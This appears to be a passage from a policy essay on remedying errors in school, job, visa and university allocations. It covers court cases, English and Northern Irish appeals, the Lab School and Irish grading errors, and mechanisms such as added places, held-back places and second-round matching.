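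The results went online on 1 May. The department closed the website on 5 May and declared the draw invalid on 13 May. By then 22,316 people had learned that they had won, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smirnov v. Clinton*. Some had quit their jobs, sold land to pay for the move, or married so that a partner could come too. With 100,000 winners and almost 15 million entries, each entrant had about a 1 in 150 chance in the second draw. If the regional quotas had made no difference, about 150 of the 22,316 would have been expected to win again.

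### Holders in court

The first winners sued to make the department honour the original draw, and lost. The district court sympathised with them but pointed out that everyone else who had entered on time had also followed the rules. "There are 19 million more stories", the judge wrote, using a higher estimate of the number of entries. The law required a random draw, and the original draw had not been random, so the court would not order the department to honour it.

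By the time the appeal was decided, the second draw had produced its own winners. In the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the first winners argued that the government should be barred from going back on its announcement because it had developed the software carelessly. The court held that this would require affirmative misconduct, and that the department had been negligent at most. It added that returning the visa numbers to the first winners would be at least as unfair to the second. The second winners, unlike the first, had relied on a lawful draw, but the court's point about unfairness would have applied to almost any group that held the places by then. A re-run creates new holders who did nothing wrong, and they become harder to displace with each month that passes.

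In Britain, the junior doctors' group RemedyUK went to court to make the government scrap its troubled online recruitment system, MTAS, and start again. Digital Health's *Junior doctors lose High Court case on MTAS* (2007) reports that the Department of Health had agreed a week earlier to stop using the website but carry on with interviews. The High Court refused to order a restart. According to a summary of *Legal Remedy UK Ltd v Secretary of State for Health* (2007), the judge thought the decision-making had been a mess, but that courts should be slow to find an abuse of power in a decision that balances policy questions and needs specialist knowledge.

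In both countries, the court let the institution's choice stand. The State Department chose to draw again, the Department of Health chose to carry on, and the people who sued lost in both cases. Neither court held that holders have a right to keep a place they got by mistake, or that wronged applicants have a right to take it from them.

Bodies that review single appointments are more willing to intervene. Australia's Merit Protection Commissioner, who reviews staffing decisions in the federal public service, overturned several recruitment decisions after agencies had used AI and automated tools in new selection processes. HR Career's *AI fails merit review* quotes the commissioner, Linda Waugh, as saying that reviews had found unintended problems with how agencies applied the principle of selection on merit. The article doesn't give the number of decisions overturned or report what happened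 to the people who had won the jobs.

In a comparative study, legal scholars from several countries consider a case very like Ana's (Zußner and colleagues 2026, *Case 3*). An invented state uses an algorithm to rank teachers and assign them to schools. Caius ranks very high but gets a distant school he did not choose, while teachers ranked below him get their first choice. In the terms used here, he has justified envy of them.

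According to most of the European answers, Caius would have a good chance of getting his own assignment annulled, often because the authority used a fully automated system without proper safeguards or could not explain the result. A Dutch court would probably annul it, according to the answer on Dutch law. According to the answer on EU law, the court would probably annul the decision for lack of adequate reasons and leave the administration to decide again. In Austria, the administrative court would have to examine the facts and replace the assignment with a lawful one. These answers barely discuss the teacher who now has the school Caius wanted, although a new decision in Caius's favour would have to take the place from someone or add a post.

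According to the American analysis, Caius is likely to do badly. It cites an applicant for a medical residency who failed to get her preferred programme through the national matching system and sued for discrimination. The court found that comparing her qualifications with those of successful candidates was not enough, partly because the programme was entitled to its own preferences.

Only the German answer, by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, deals directly with the person who already holds the post. Caius would bring a competitor suit, a claim that contests a rival's appointment. He could challenge his own assignment and that of the teacher who got his preferred post, but not the other assignments, because they don't infringe his rights. The court would annul the rival's assignment because German law doesn't allow full automation of decisions that involve judgement. To get the post himself,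 Caius would also have to prove that the rival was less suitable, and the court would award it to him only if the administration had no other lawful choice. More likely, the court would order a new decision without the algorithm, and the administration could appoint the same rival again if it gave better reasons.

The rival can therefore lose the post, at least for a time, before anyone has shown that Caius deserved it more. But the suit can affect only two assignments, so everybody else keeps their place. If Ana brought such a suit over A, it would put Ben's place at risk but not Cleo's. If she won, the resulting swap would give Ben justified envy of Cleo, and he would have to sue Cleo himself to get B.

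## Adding a place for the wronged applicant

Ana's complaint would not threaten Ben's place if A could take them both. Suppose again that the clerk has recorded her 90 as 65, so that Ben has A, Cleo has B, Ana has C and Dan has nothing. A then creates a second place and gives it to Ana. Ben and Cleo keep the better places they got through the error, and Dan can have Ana's old place at C. Everyone does at least as well as in the corrected match, and nobody loses an offer.

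A place created in this way after the allocation is an added place, and someone has to pay for it. A now has two people to teach or employ instead of one, and if Dan takes C, the system serves four people on a budget for three. The district could keep the total at three by closing C, but C would then lose its only pupil because of someone else's mistake, and Dan could fairly ask why he can't have an unused place.

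### What an extra place does to other applicants

Under deferred acceptance, an extra place at any school never leaves an applicant with a worse assignment, as long as everyone's lists and priorities stay the same. Suppose someone ended up worse off. Then, when the algorithm runs with the extra place, some school must reject an applicant who had a place there in the old allocation. Let the first such rejection be of applicant x by school s. At that moment s has filled all its places with people who rank above x. It has at least as many places as before, and x had one of the old ones, so one of these people, y, was not at s in the old allocation. Since y's old school has not yet rejected y, y must have applied to s first and therefore prefers s. But then y had justified envy of x in the old allocation, which is impossible because that allocation was stable.

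The proof assumes the same priorities before and after the place is added, so a district has to correct the error before it relies on the result. If A had opened a second place and rerun the match on the recorded scores, Ben and Cleo would have got A, Ana would have got B and Dan would have got C. The proof also covers only which place each person gets, so it doesn't account for the fact that Ben may like A less with another pupil in it.

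A district that can afford a few extra seats may want to put them where they help most. Gale and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bobbio and others that finding the best way to expand schools is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. A district can spread ten extra seats over ten schools in 92,378 ways, and 50 seats over 50 schools in about 5 × 10²⁸ ways.

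Adding seats one at a time, each where it helps most, can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first student in line for school X has a seat at their second choice and would move up one rank, while the next in line has a seat at their sixth choice and would move up five. At school Y, each of the next two students would move up two ranks. Assume nobody wants the seats they would leave. With one seat to add, the district should choose Y. With two, it should put both at X, for a gain of six ranks, but a district that chooses one seat at a time will put both at Y and gain four.

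An institution correcting an error can often avoid this problem because it knows whom it wronged and where they should have gone. Under the best-of-both repair, for example, the corrected match determines where the extra seats go. The choice becomes difficult again if the institution cannot add as many seats as that repair needs.

### School appeals in England

English schools add places for individual children every year. A family can appeal for free to an independent panel, separately for each school that refused their child. In *School Choice with Appeals*, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026) point out that a successful appeal admits an additional child without displacing anyone.

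Under the *School Admission Appeals Code 2022*, the panel first checks whether a mistake, such as unlawful admission arrangements, cost the child a place. If so, the appeal normally succeeds. The panel must also uphold the appeal if admitting more children would not harm the school's education or use of resources. A school cannot prove harm just by showing that it has reached its published admission number. It has to show how another pupil would affect things like class sizes, staffing and the children already there, including as the year group moves up the school.

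If neither ground applies, the panel weighs the harm against the family's reasons, including what the school offers that the allocated one does not. It considers each case separately. If more children have strong enough cases than the school can admit, the panel compares those cases and chooses the strongest.

Ana would therefore win her appeal for a place at A because of the error, without having to give any reason for preferring A. The guarantee is weaker when a mistake affects many children. If several of them should have had places, and admitting them all would seriously harm the school, the panel then weighs their cases, and some of the wronged children may lose. A school that had lost half its applications for 100 seats would owe places to about 50 children, and adding them all would almost certainly harm the school.

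The rules also make it easier to appeal against direct harm than indirect harm. When the clerk enters Dan's 60 as 95, Ana loses her place at A and Ben loses his at B. If the mistake is only in A's records, Ana can point to it in an appeal to A. Ben has a harder case because he would have to appeal to B, which applied its own rules correctly. Panels must also consider the area's co-ordinated arrangements, which may help him.

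In infant classes, the first three years of school, the test is stricter if admitting another child would take the class over the legal size limit. A wronged child can still win, but other families have to show that the refusal was unreasonable, which under the Code means "perverse". A family's good reasons for preferring the school are not enough.

Outside infant classes, a panel that weighs families' reasons can create justified envy even when the original allocation contained no mistake. Suppose the clerk recorded every score correctly, and Dan, who has no place, persuades a panel to admit him to B because he needs to be there. Cleo has a place at C, would prefer B and has a higher score than Dan, but she did not appeal. She now has justified envy of him. The panel could not have protected her, because it may not take account of the waiting list or of the fact that children on it have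 not appealed.

Cerrone and colleagues saw the same effect in a laboratory experiment with 1,022 participants, which also examined how appeals change the way families rank schools. When appeals could succeed only if a school had violated the applicant's priority, they left the stable results of deferred acceptance unchanged. When appeals could also succeed by chance, the researchers' simple stand-in for a panel's judgement, they sometimes left seats empty and created new justified envy.

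Whether this is a defect depends on the panel's purpose. A panel that considers a child's needs deliberately looks at things the priorities leave out. But added places go only to families who appeal, and Cerrone and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which disadvantaged and minority pupils were less likely to get into a top-choice school through an appeal.

### How often English appeals succeed

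The latest figures, in the Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England* (2026), are for children starting in the 2025/26 school year.

| Classes | Appeals heard | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | 4,757 | 387 | 8.1% |
| Other primary | 2,870 | 759 | 26.4% |
| Secondary | 27,084 | 5,268 | 19.5% |
| All | 34,711 | 6,414 | 18.5% |

The 6,414 successful appeals amount to about 0.4 per cent of new admissions. Numbers have been falling, and so has the secondary success rate, from 26.3 per cent in 2016. A family's chances depend heavily on where it lives. Panels upheld 32.7 per cent of secondary appeals in the North East and 8.3 per cent in London, and the London borough of Haringey upheld none of 65. Cerrone and colleagues report that panels in Sunderland upheld 39 of 41 the year before.

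These statistics group children wrongly refused a place with children whose families had strong reasons, so we cannot work out from them how many mistakes the system corrects. The infant figure gives a rough idea, because families' reasons count for so little in those appeals. It suggests that at most about one infant appeal in twelve uncovers a mistake that lost the child a place. Secondary schools often have more complicated criteria and may make more mistakes.

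Panels also make mistakes. Between April and November 2025, the Department for Education upheld 45 complaints about the way panels had handled appeals. In 19 of these cases it asked for a fresh appeal, which gives the family another hearing but does not guarantee a place.

### Northern Ireland's narrower appeal

In Northern Ireland, *The Education (Northern Ireland) Order 1997* (1997) allows ordinary appeals only on the ground that the school did not apply its admissions criteria, or applied them wrongly. The tribunal does not weigh the reasons for and against admission. If it finds such an error, it must order the school to admit the child, unless the school would have refused the child anyway. A separate body considers children with exceptional reasons for needing a particular school.

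In its circular *The Procedure for Transfer from Primary to Post-Primary Education*, the Northern Ireland Department of Education (2025) warns schools that exceeding their approved numbers without permission is unlawful. They may not even teach a child as a "guest" while the family waits for the tribunal. The Department explains that an extra pupil at one school often means one fewer at another nearby. But children whom a tribunal orders a school to admit do not count towards the limit that year.

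A school that keeps losing appeals and does nothing about it may face sanctions. The Department can withhold funding for the extra pupils, so the school bears the expense of its mistake. It can also lower the school's admissions number in later years to bring the total back down, but future applicants then compete for fewer places because of an error made before they applied.

Young reported in *NI schools lose more than 120 appeals against post primary admission decisions* that families lodged more than 800 appeals in 2021, up from about 250 the year before. Schools had to choose pupils without the usual transfer tests, which were cancelled because of the pandemic. They lost about 15 per cent of the appeals, a little below the English rate, but each loss should mean that a school's mistake had denied a child a place.

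### New York's Lab School

In April 2019 New York City's education department told 144 students that they should have been offered places at the Lab School for Collaborative Studies, a selective public high school in Manhattan. The department said only that the school had made an error in evaluating and ranking its applicants. It offered them places and, according to Chalkbeat's *Initially rejected, 144 students learn they were accepted*, did not withdraw any of the school's existing offers.

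Many families had already accepted offers elsewhere when they heard by phone on a Monday about Lab's offer, and they had until Friday to decide. A local parents' council asked for more time, and the department dropped the deadline. Chalkbeat's *After Lab School admissions error, NYC officials remove deadline to accept offers* (2019) reports that officials expected 185 students in the new class, instead of the usual 120, and said the school could take up to 200. The council wanted to know how Lab would cope with the larger class.

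That was a reasonable thing to ask before giving up another school. Gale and colleagues describe a case, apparently this one, in which many students refused new seats at a school they had preferred to their assigned one before the match, because it now had fewer resources for each student. By staying where they were, they also kept seats that would have gone to other students without the error.

Eric Goldberg, a council member whose daughter was offered one of the extra seats, thought the department had corrected only part of the damage. Students whom Lab had wrongly rejected had taken places at other schools and pushed out other students, who ended up at schools they had ranked lower. The department disagreed, saying that no single school had many students with new offers from Lab and that schools had already allowed for some students to leave.

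The department was talking about empty seats, but Goldberg was talking about students, who could have missed their first choice because someone who belonged at Lab had taken the place, even if no seat ever fell vacant. The department may still have been right that the overall effect was small, because the students whom Lab admitted by mistake would otherwise have taken seats at other schools. For roughly every student pushed down a list, another may have moved up, though this doesn't help the students who were pushed down.

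Alvin Roth, an economist who worked on the design of the city's match, suggested a fuller correction on his blog, Market Designer (2019). He would have rerun the algorithm with the correct rankings and offered every student harmed by the error, including those harmed at other schools, the place they should have had. He expected there to be few such students, because applicants listed at most a dozen of the city's hundreds of programmes, which tended to keep rejection chains short. He also thought schools could make room, since their capacity limits were "somewhat arbitrary". The department announced new offers only at Lab.

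Two weeks later, a separate mistake emerged at Lab Middle School, in the same building. Chalkbeat's *Lab Middle School experiences admissions snafu, weeks after high school problems* reports that 51 students had wrongly missed out, and that nobody noticed until a parent asked for their child's ranking. The department again added offers without withdrawing any, and this time did not expect to exceed the school's capacity.

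An added place is worth less the later it comes. CommonWealth Beacon reported that 62 of the applicants affected by Boston's grading error had not received a place at any exam school. For 25 of them, the school year they had applied for was already under way when the error came to light.

### Ireland's calculated grades

The COVID-19 pandemic prevented Ireland from holding its school-leaving examinations as usual in 2020. Schools estimated each student's marks, and a statistical model adjusted them to a national standard. The model was supposed to use each class's earlier exam results in Irish, English and mathematics, plus each student's two best other subjects. Because of an error in one line of code, it used the two weakest instead. The Department of Education and Skills' *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020) describes this and two smaller errors, one of which included a subject that should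 not have counted.

Students received their grades on 7 September, and the first round of university offers followed four days later. The department discovered the main error on 30 September, and on 3 October it raised the grades of 6,100 students. The education minister told the Oireachtas (2020), Ireland's parliament, that 485 of them received a new offer as a result, all for the current academic year. The other 92 per cent received no new offer, either because their corrected grades were still too low for a course they preferred or for some other reason.

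Universities made room partly by adding places. Some of the 485 were switching courses, and the minister told the Oireachtas that the places they left could go to other applicants in later rounds, just as C goes to Dan when Ana moves up to A.

Places were harder to add on some courses than on others. The University Times reported that Trinity College Dublin's schools of medicine and dentistry had already declined to take extra students that year. The university said it would try to find places for wrongly graded students if the government paid for them in full. The Irish Times' *Leaving Cert Q&A* warned that students might be unable to take up new offers on some very popular courses.

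Some students had received grades that were too high, and the department let those grades stand. Irish practice is not to lower marks when a check shows they were too generous, and the students were not at fault. But some of them may have taken university places from others whose grades were correct. Those others were in the same position as Ana, Ben and Cleo when the clerk records Dan as 95, and raising the 6,100 grades did not help them. The Journal (2020) reported that the minister had not committed to identifying these applicants or creating places for them. The department's chief inspector thought there were few of them, according to RTÉ (2020).

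The department had already run all the students' data through the corrected model, so it could have worked out which offers had resulted from inflated grades and who would have received those offers instead. Ireland protected everyone who had gained from the error and compensated people with errors in their own files, but not people harmed by errors in other people's files.

### Extra medical seats in India

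Indian courts have had to decide whether they can add a place when a regulator has fixed the number of places. The main decision is the Supreme Court of India's *S. Krishna Sradha v. The State of Andhra Pradesh* (2019). The authorities had denied a student the priority she was due for an undergraduate medical place reserved for people with sporting achievements. By the time a lower court agreed with her, the term had started and the 30 September admission deadline had passed or was about to. That court awarded her 500,000 rupees but no place.

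The Supreme Court held that money alone was not enough in such cases. Before a court can order a seat, the candidate must have acted promptly, not been at fault and ranked above the last person admitted, and the authorities must have broken the rules. In the "rarest of rare cases", the court may then order one or two extra seats in the same year, but only until 30 October. It may also cancel the admission of the lowest-ranked student, after hearing that student, if they would not have got in had the candidate been admitted. If it is too late for the current year, the court may order a seat in the next one.

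A seat in the next year can be added to the intake or, if the college was to blame, taken from the seats allotted to its management. The judges recognised that taking it from the normal intake could deprive a blameless applicant of a place that year. Because they allowed only one or two extra seats, the remedy does not suit an error affecting a whole ranking.

A year later, in *National Medical Commission v. Mothukuru Sriyah Koumudi* (2020), the same court was stricter about adding seats. A private college had refused to complete a doctor's admission to a postgraduate surgery course and had given the seat to someone 2,000 ranks below her. A lower court ordered an extra seat on 18 September, less than three weeks after the deadline. The Supreme Court ruled in December that courts could not order admissions beyond the number the regulator had approved, although it said that the principles of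 the 2019 decision applied to postgraduate courses.

The judges let the lower-ranked doctor stay. He might not have known about the college's conduct, and cancelling his admission so late would not have freed the seat for anyone else. They ordered the college to pay the rejected doctor a million rupees and give her one of its management seats the following year. This put much of the burden on the college that caused the harm, but it left one fewer management seat for the next year's applicants.

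Later decisions have not settled how far courts may go. In 2024 the Supreme Court ordered an extra seat at a medical institute in Nagpur, provided the candidate had not already found a place at a college of his choice. It cited that order in *Malyavi Gupta vs State of Haryana* (2026), where it sided with a doctor whom the authorities had wrongly kept out of a late admission round. Medical Dialogues reported that the regulator had urged the Court not to create a seat, arguing that this would lead to a flood of similar claims.

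Even a successful claim can take years. In *The Secretary, National Medical Commission v. Sanjana Thakur* (2026), a state court had ordered a student's admission in July 2023, after the authorities failed to detect a fraud in time. According to LiveLaw, the Supreme Court changed the order in 2026 to give the student a place for 2026–27.

### How fixed the number is

An institution that says it has no more places may mean that adding one would be impossible, illegal, expensive or merely inconvenient. The table lists the kinds of place discussed so far, from easiest to hardest to add.

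| Place | What sets the number | Who could add one |
|---|---|---|
| School seat in England | The school's published admission number | An appeal panel |
| School seat in Northern Ireland | The Department's approved number | A tribunal after a mistake, or the Department |
| Job | The employer's budget and need | The employer |
| University course in Ireland | Teaching capacity and state funding | The university, usually with government money |
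| Medical seat in India | The regulator's approved intake | The regulator, or the Supreme Court in rare cases |
| American diversity visa | An annual total set by law | Congress |
| Donated liver | The number of donors | Nobody |

The order is only approximate, because how hard it is to add one more place varies within each kind. Lab normally had classes of 120 and could take 200. In the Koumudi case, the college told the court it had no objection to an extra seat, but the regulator appealed. The limit there was legal, since the college would presumably not have agreed if it had no room to teach another surgeon.

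An extra pupil leaves after a few years, but an employer that hires Cleo as well as Dan may pay a second salary for decades. A large warehouse can offset the extra hire by hiring one fewer person the next month. But a school cannot appoint two head teachers, even if the second candidate has a strong case.

When the place is a visa or a liver, adding one means taking it from somebody else. If a hospital wrongly passes over a patient, it cannot create another liver, and a court cannot order it to. The hospital can only offer the patient a better position in line for the next liver, and that position would otherwise have gone to another patient.

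Adding someone is often easier at an earlier stage of a selection. The American visa lottery picks twice as many winners as there are visas, so the government could have added a wrongly omitted entrant to the list without issuing an extra visa, although the other winners' chances of getting one would have fallen slightly. An employer with one job can usually interview eleven people instead of ten. If its software wrongly rejects an applicant before the interviews, the employer can correct the mistake with an extra hour-long interview, provided it finds out before it makes the offer.

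## Holding places back and running a second round

An institution that can't easily add a place after the allocation can hold one back during it. Suppose institution A has two places but fills only one in the first round, while B and C have one place each. A clerk records Ana's score of 90 as 65, so Ben gets A, Cleo gets B, Ana gets C and Dan gets nothing. When A finds the mistake, it gives Ana its second place, and Dan takes the place she leaves at C. Nobody loses an offer, and the result is the same as if all four places had been allocated using Ana's correct score.

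If A had filled both openings at the start, Ben and Cleo would have got them, and Ana would have been placed at B. A could then have corrected its decision about Ana only by taking Cleo's place away from her or paying for a third place.

A held-back place is one that an institution keeps empty in the first round so that it can correct errors. Its budget already covers the place, but some applicants have to wait for it. If the clerk makes no mistake, Ana gets a place at A, Ben at B and Cleo at C in the first round. After the deadline for complaints, A releases its held-back second place. Ben moves up to A, Cleo moves up to B, and Dan gets the place at C.

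| Applicant | First round, Ana recorded as 65 | After the correction | First round, no error | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | C | A | A | A |
| Ben | A | A | B | A |
| Cleo | B | B | C | B |
| Dan | No place | C | No place | C |

The final allocation is the same whether or not the clerk made the mistake, but three people change places late if she didn't and two if she did. Dan waits in both cases. He could have had C from the start if A had filled both its openings, but by the time C has room for him he may have paid for a private school or moved away.

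It matters which school holds the place. If the clerk records Cleo's 70 as 50, the first round places Ana at A, Ben at B and Dan at C, and leaves Cleo without a place. Holding a place at A still produces the corrected match, because Ben moves up to A and Cleo takes B. A spare place at C would have let Cleo go there, but it would not have helped Ana in the earlier case, because she already had C and wanted A.

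One held place is not enough to fully correct the mistake if the clerk enters Dan's 60 as 95. The first round then gives Dan A, Ana B and Ben C, and leaves Cleo out. With the held place, Ana moves to A, Ben to B and Cleo to C. Everyone has a place, but Ben should have had A and Cleo should have had B. If Dan keeps his place at A, fully correcting the mistake requires a third place there.

### How many places to hold

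Suppose a district upholds an average of about six corrections a year, and the mistakes happen independently. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance of exactly k corrections in a year as e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the average, here 6. The chances for every k from 0 to 10 add up to 0.957, so ten held places cover all the corrections in about 96 per cent of years. Six places would be enough in 61 per cent of years, and twelve in 99 per cent. With ten held, the district releases about four unused places in an average year.

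The average is an estimate. If the true figure is nine, ten places are enough in only 71 per cent of years. A new system has no past corrections on which to base the estimate, and a district where few families notice mistakes will have a low average even if mistakes are common.

The calculation also assumes that any held place can serve any wronged pupil. Suppose the six corrections fall evenly across ten schools, and each pupil needs a place at the school that made the mistake. Each school then has an average of 0.6 corrections a year. If every school holds two places, all ten schools have enough in only 79 per cent of years. To be as reliable as ten shared places, each school has to hold three, or thirty in total. Running rejection chains backwards can let schools share some held places, as when the held place at A let Cleo have B, but only by moving other pupils.

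The Poisson model fails when one mistake harms many people. Suppose 24 years in 25 pass without any error, and in the other year a faulty file causes 150 pupils to lose their places. The average is still six a year, and ten held places are still enough in 96 per cent of years. But holding no places would be enough just as often, and in the bad year the ten would help only 10 of the 150 pupils. New York's Lab School wrongly turned away more students in 2019 than it usually admits in a year, and no school could keep that many places empty. Held places can correct the occasional mistyped score, but after an error that affects a whole ranking, the institution has to add places or withdraw offers.

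Holding places back also gives schools a way to evade the rules. *The New York City High School Match* (2005), by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, reports that before the city introduced deferred acceptance, a substantial number of its high schools apparently hid places from the central administration so that they could fill them later. *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (2009), by the same economists, quotes a deputy chancellor's example of a school that meant to take 100 pupils, declared 40 places and filled the other 60 outside the process. A district that holds places back for corrections should therefore publish how many there are, what they are for and when it will release them. It should also fill any unused places in the ordinary priority order, because otherwise a school could gain by finding no errors and then choosing who gets the places.

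Economists usually use "reserved seats" to mean seats set aside for a group, such as pupils from low-income families, rather than places held back for a second round. In the systems that Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson review, a school fills these seats in the same round as the rest.

### Refilling the places that pupils give up

Many school districts need a second round anyway, because pupils leave. In New York, about a tenth of the pupils who get a public high school place in March don't take it up in September, according to *Dynamic Matching in School Choice* (Feigenbaum, Kanoria and colleagues, 2020). Many of them have chosen a private or charter school. Some schools therefore admit more pupils than they have seats for, though usually not many more, because they are short of rooms and teachers.

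A school could make its reserve from the same margin. If it has 100 seats and expects a tenth of its pupils not to come, it needs 111 offers to fill them. If it makes 105 offers, it can expect to have five or six seats left for corrections. The number who don't come varies from year to year, so this reserve is less dependable than places kept empty on purpose. Schools also learn of many departures only when pupils fail to turn up for class, and by then a pupil waiting for a correction has already started at the wrong school.

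Most American districts with central admissions refill places from waiting lists. A pupil goes on the list of every school they ranked above the one they got, and each list is ordered by first-round priority. When a seat comes free, the school offers it to the next pupil on its list, who usually has just under a week to decide. A pupil who accepts often leaves a seat at another school, which then has to offer that seat to the next pupil on its own list. In Boston, Washington and New York's kindergartens, this can continue for several months after the school year starts.

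Feigenbaum and colleagues give an example with six pupils and six schools with one seat each. All the pupils rank the schools in the same order and have equal priority, so a lottery decides who goes where. The pupil assigned to the top-ranked school then leaves the system. If the district fills the gap in the original lottery order, the other five pupils each move up one school. If it reverses the order, the pupil at the lowest-ranked school moves to the top-ranked one, and the other four stay where they are.

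The paper builds this idea into a two-round procedure. The first round is ordinary deferred acceptance, with one lottery number per pupil to break ties in priority. Pupils then find out about their options outside the system and send in new lists, and the district runs deferred acceptance again. In this second round, each school puts the pupils it already has at the top of its order, so nobody can lose a place they want to keep. Other applicants follow by their usual priority, such as having a sibling at the school. Among applicants with the same priority, the pupil with the worst lottery number in the first round comes first.

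Reversing the lottery reduces movement because a pupil never leaves a school while another with the same preferences and priorities arrives there. If one left for a better school in the second round while the other arrived from a worse one, the arriving pupil would have had the worse lottery number in the first round and so the better number in the second. That pupil could then have had the better school too, and would have taken it.

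Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that in a large system the choice of lottery order doesn't affect a pupil's overall chance of ending up at each school, provided the order of schools by demand is the same in both rounds. Pupils also do best to list schools honestly in both rounds, as long as their only change of mind is to drop schools in favour of an offer from outside. Giving the vacated seats first to pupils without any school would be simpler, but a pupil could exploit this by listing only a few top schools in the first round, as Feigenbaum, Kanoria and colleagues (2017) point out in an earlier version of the paper.

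The 2020 paper tests the procedure on the lists that 81,884 New York pupils submitted for the 2004–05 school year. About 9 per cent of them left the public system, and 74,366 remained for the second round. The percentages below are shares of these 74,366.

| Second round | Pupils moved between schools | First choice | No school |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1% | 9.3% |
| Original lottery order | 7,797 | 55.4% | 5.9% |
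| Reversed lottery order | 3,391 | 54.5% | 5.8% |

Reversing the order cut the number of moves by more than half, although about 700 fewer pupils got their first choice. In the simulation, pupils either left or kept the same list.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many pupils would change schools when a held place is released because no wronged pupil needed it. With the original order, there was roughly one move between schools for each pupil who left the system. If released places behave in the same way, the four unused places in an average year would cause about four pupils to change schools late. That is a small number for a district, but each of those pupils may already have bought a uniform for the first school.

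Feigenbaum and colleagues also simulated waiting lists in stages, each representing the time pupils take to act. When pupils needed a stage both to answer an offer and to give up their old seat, the lists took about 17 stages to settle in the original order and 33 in the reversed order. When pupils answered at once and were slow only to give up their old seats, the lists took 12 stages in the original order and 9 in the reversed order. If a stage lasts a week, as districts' deadlines suggest, even the fastest list takes about two months to settle. A wronged pupil on a waiting list may also have to wait for several other families to decide, so a single central round is a much better way to correct errors.

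### When the second round corrects mistakes

Feigenbaum and colleagues assume that places come free because pupils leave, and that the priorities in the first round were right. If some were wrong, the district has to correct them before it runs the second round. Ana then ranks above everyone else at A and takes the first place that comes free there. If the rules guarantee first-round places, Ben and Cleo keep the ones they got through the mistake, and Ana stays at C unless A has a held-back or vacated place.

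If every pupil has a different score, the second round needs no special rule in favour of wronged applicants, because a pupil who would have got into a school but for an error ranks above everyone the school rightly refused. The district also can't reverse the order to reduce the number of late moves. If A releases its second place and nobody has made a mistake, sending Dan straight to A would spare Ben and Cleo a late move, but both would then have justified envy of him.

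Where a lottery breaks ties, reversing it for the second round can make an earlier mistake worse. Suppose 400 pupils with equal priority want 100 seats, and the district loses the file of the pupil who drew number 12 and should have had a seat. When ten pupils leave, the district fills their seats in reverse order, starting with number 400. Numbers 391 to 400 get the seats, and number 12 is now last in line, behind pupils who rightly lost the draw. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that families may accept a reversed lottery as fair because it favours pupils who drew badly, but number 12 drew well. A district should therefore make its corrections first, using the original numbers, and reverse the order only for the seats that are left.

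A held place can also correct a mistake that left a pupil out of the draw altogether. If the pupil would have had a one-in-four chance, the district can run a separate draw that gives them a one-in-four chance of a held place. On average, four such pupils would need one held place in total.

The district also has to decide which of a family's rankings of schools to use in the second round. Narita (2015), in *Match or Mismatch*, studied the roughly 7 per cent of New York families who applied again in spring 2005, about five months after their first application. At least 70 per cent of them asked for a school they had originally ranked below the one they got, or had not ranked at all. Most said they had learned something new about the schools or about what they wanted.

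If the district uses Ana's old list, it may offer her a place she no longer wants, though she can refuse it. If it lets only her write a new list, it gives her more than she lost through the error. The simplest consistent rule is to offer wronged pupils the places they should have received under their old lists, and then open the round to new lists from everyone.

Narita also estimated that families came to like their assigned school more after the match. Some wronged pupils will therefore turn down a correction, as many did when New York added seats. A district will hold back too many places if it sizes its reserve by the number of errors it finds instead of the number of offers pupils accept.

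The second round must be open to people who already have a place. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson describe a Turkish system in which private universities fill their places first, and only applicants who get nothing may then apply to public ones. In their example with five applicants, one public place stays empty although two people with private places would prefer it, and an applicant who would have taken one of the private places gets nothing. Under such a rule, Ana's place at C would keep her out of the round meant to get her into A.

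### Appeals in New York and San Francisco

In the first year of New York's new high school match, pupils made just over 5,100 appeals, and officials granted about 2,600 of them case by case, according to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, three economists who had helped design the match. About 300 of the appeals came from pupils who had got their first choice. The economists wrote that an efficient appeals process was still a priority.

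In the 2004–05 data, Narita found a process that looked more like a second round. Any family could apply again by naming up to three schools and giving a written reason to the child's guidance counsellor, and the child kept the original place if the application failed. But staff decided each case at their discretion. Narita estimated that a central algorithm would have more than doubled families' gains, because it could consider everyone's new lists at once. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues wrote in 2009 that later rounds of the match placed pupils who had appealed as well as those without a school.

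InsideSchools' *Kids win one-quarter of high school appeals* reported that by 2013 only about a quarter of appeals succeeded. Officials granted 605 that year because the journey to school took more than 75 minutes. They thought more families were content with their places because a change in policy had let pupils who already had a match apply in the second round. Pupils who got a new match in that round couldn't appeal to have the old one back, according to a handout from a New York middle school, MS 447's *Round 2 Results and Appeals* (2013). MS 447's *2019 High School Admissions* (2019) states that a pupil needed both an offer and a reason from a fixed list to appeal that year.

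These were mostly appeals about hardship or a change of mind, so the numbers are a poor measure of how many errors the city corrected. But they show that a system can decide thousands of late requests in a few weeks if it has places for the pupils.

San Francisco's school district, SFUSD, treats winning an appeal and getting a place as separate steps. Families can appeal if a medical or family hardship means the assigned school can't meet the child's needs. An independent committee decides, and an approved appeal applies to only one school. According to the district's guide, *Medical and Family Hardship Appeals*, the child then gets the highest tiebreaker in the second round and the waiting pool, and a place if there is space. A district could treat corrected errors the same way. It would never have to withdraw an offer or exceed a school's capacity, but a wronged pupil could win the appeal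 and still have no place at the school. Holding back a few places would make this happen less often.

### Trading places

An appeals round could also let pupils trade places using the top trading cycles algorithm, which Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson trace to a problem about people who each own a house and might prefer someone else's. Each pupil would start with the place they have and point to the holder of the place they want most. Whenever pupils point to one another in a closed loop, each takes the place of the pupil they pointed to and drops out. The rest point again, until nobody can gain from a trade.

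A trading round can repair an error that benefited nobody. In the earlier case where student 3 lists West first, students 1 and 2 wrongly hold each other's seats at North and South, and restoring stability with the fewest changes would leave them there. In a trading round, the two students point to each other and swap. The district doesn't need a spare seat or even need to know that it made a mistake.

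Trading doesn't help Ana, because she has C and wants A, but Ben has A and wants to keep it. If everyone ranks the places in the same order, whoever has the better one has no reason to trade, and most errors worth complaining about have given someone else a better place than the person complaining. Held-back places can make a trade possible, since Ana can give up C for the empty place at A, and Dan can then take C.

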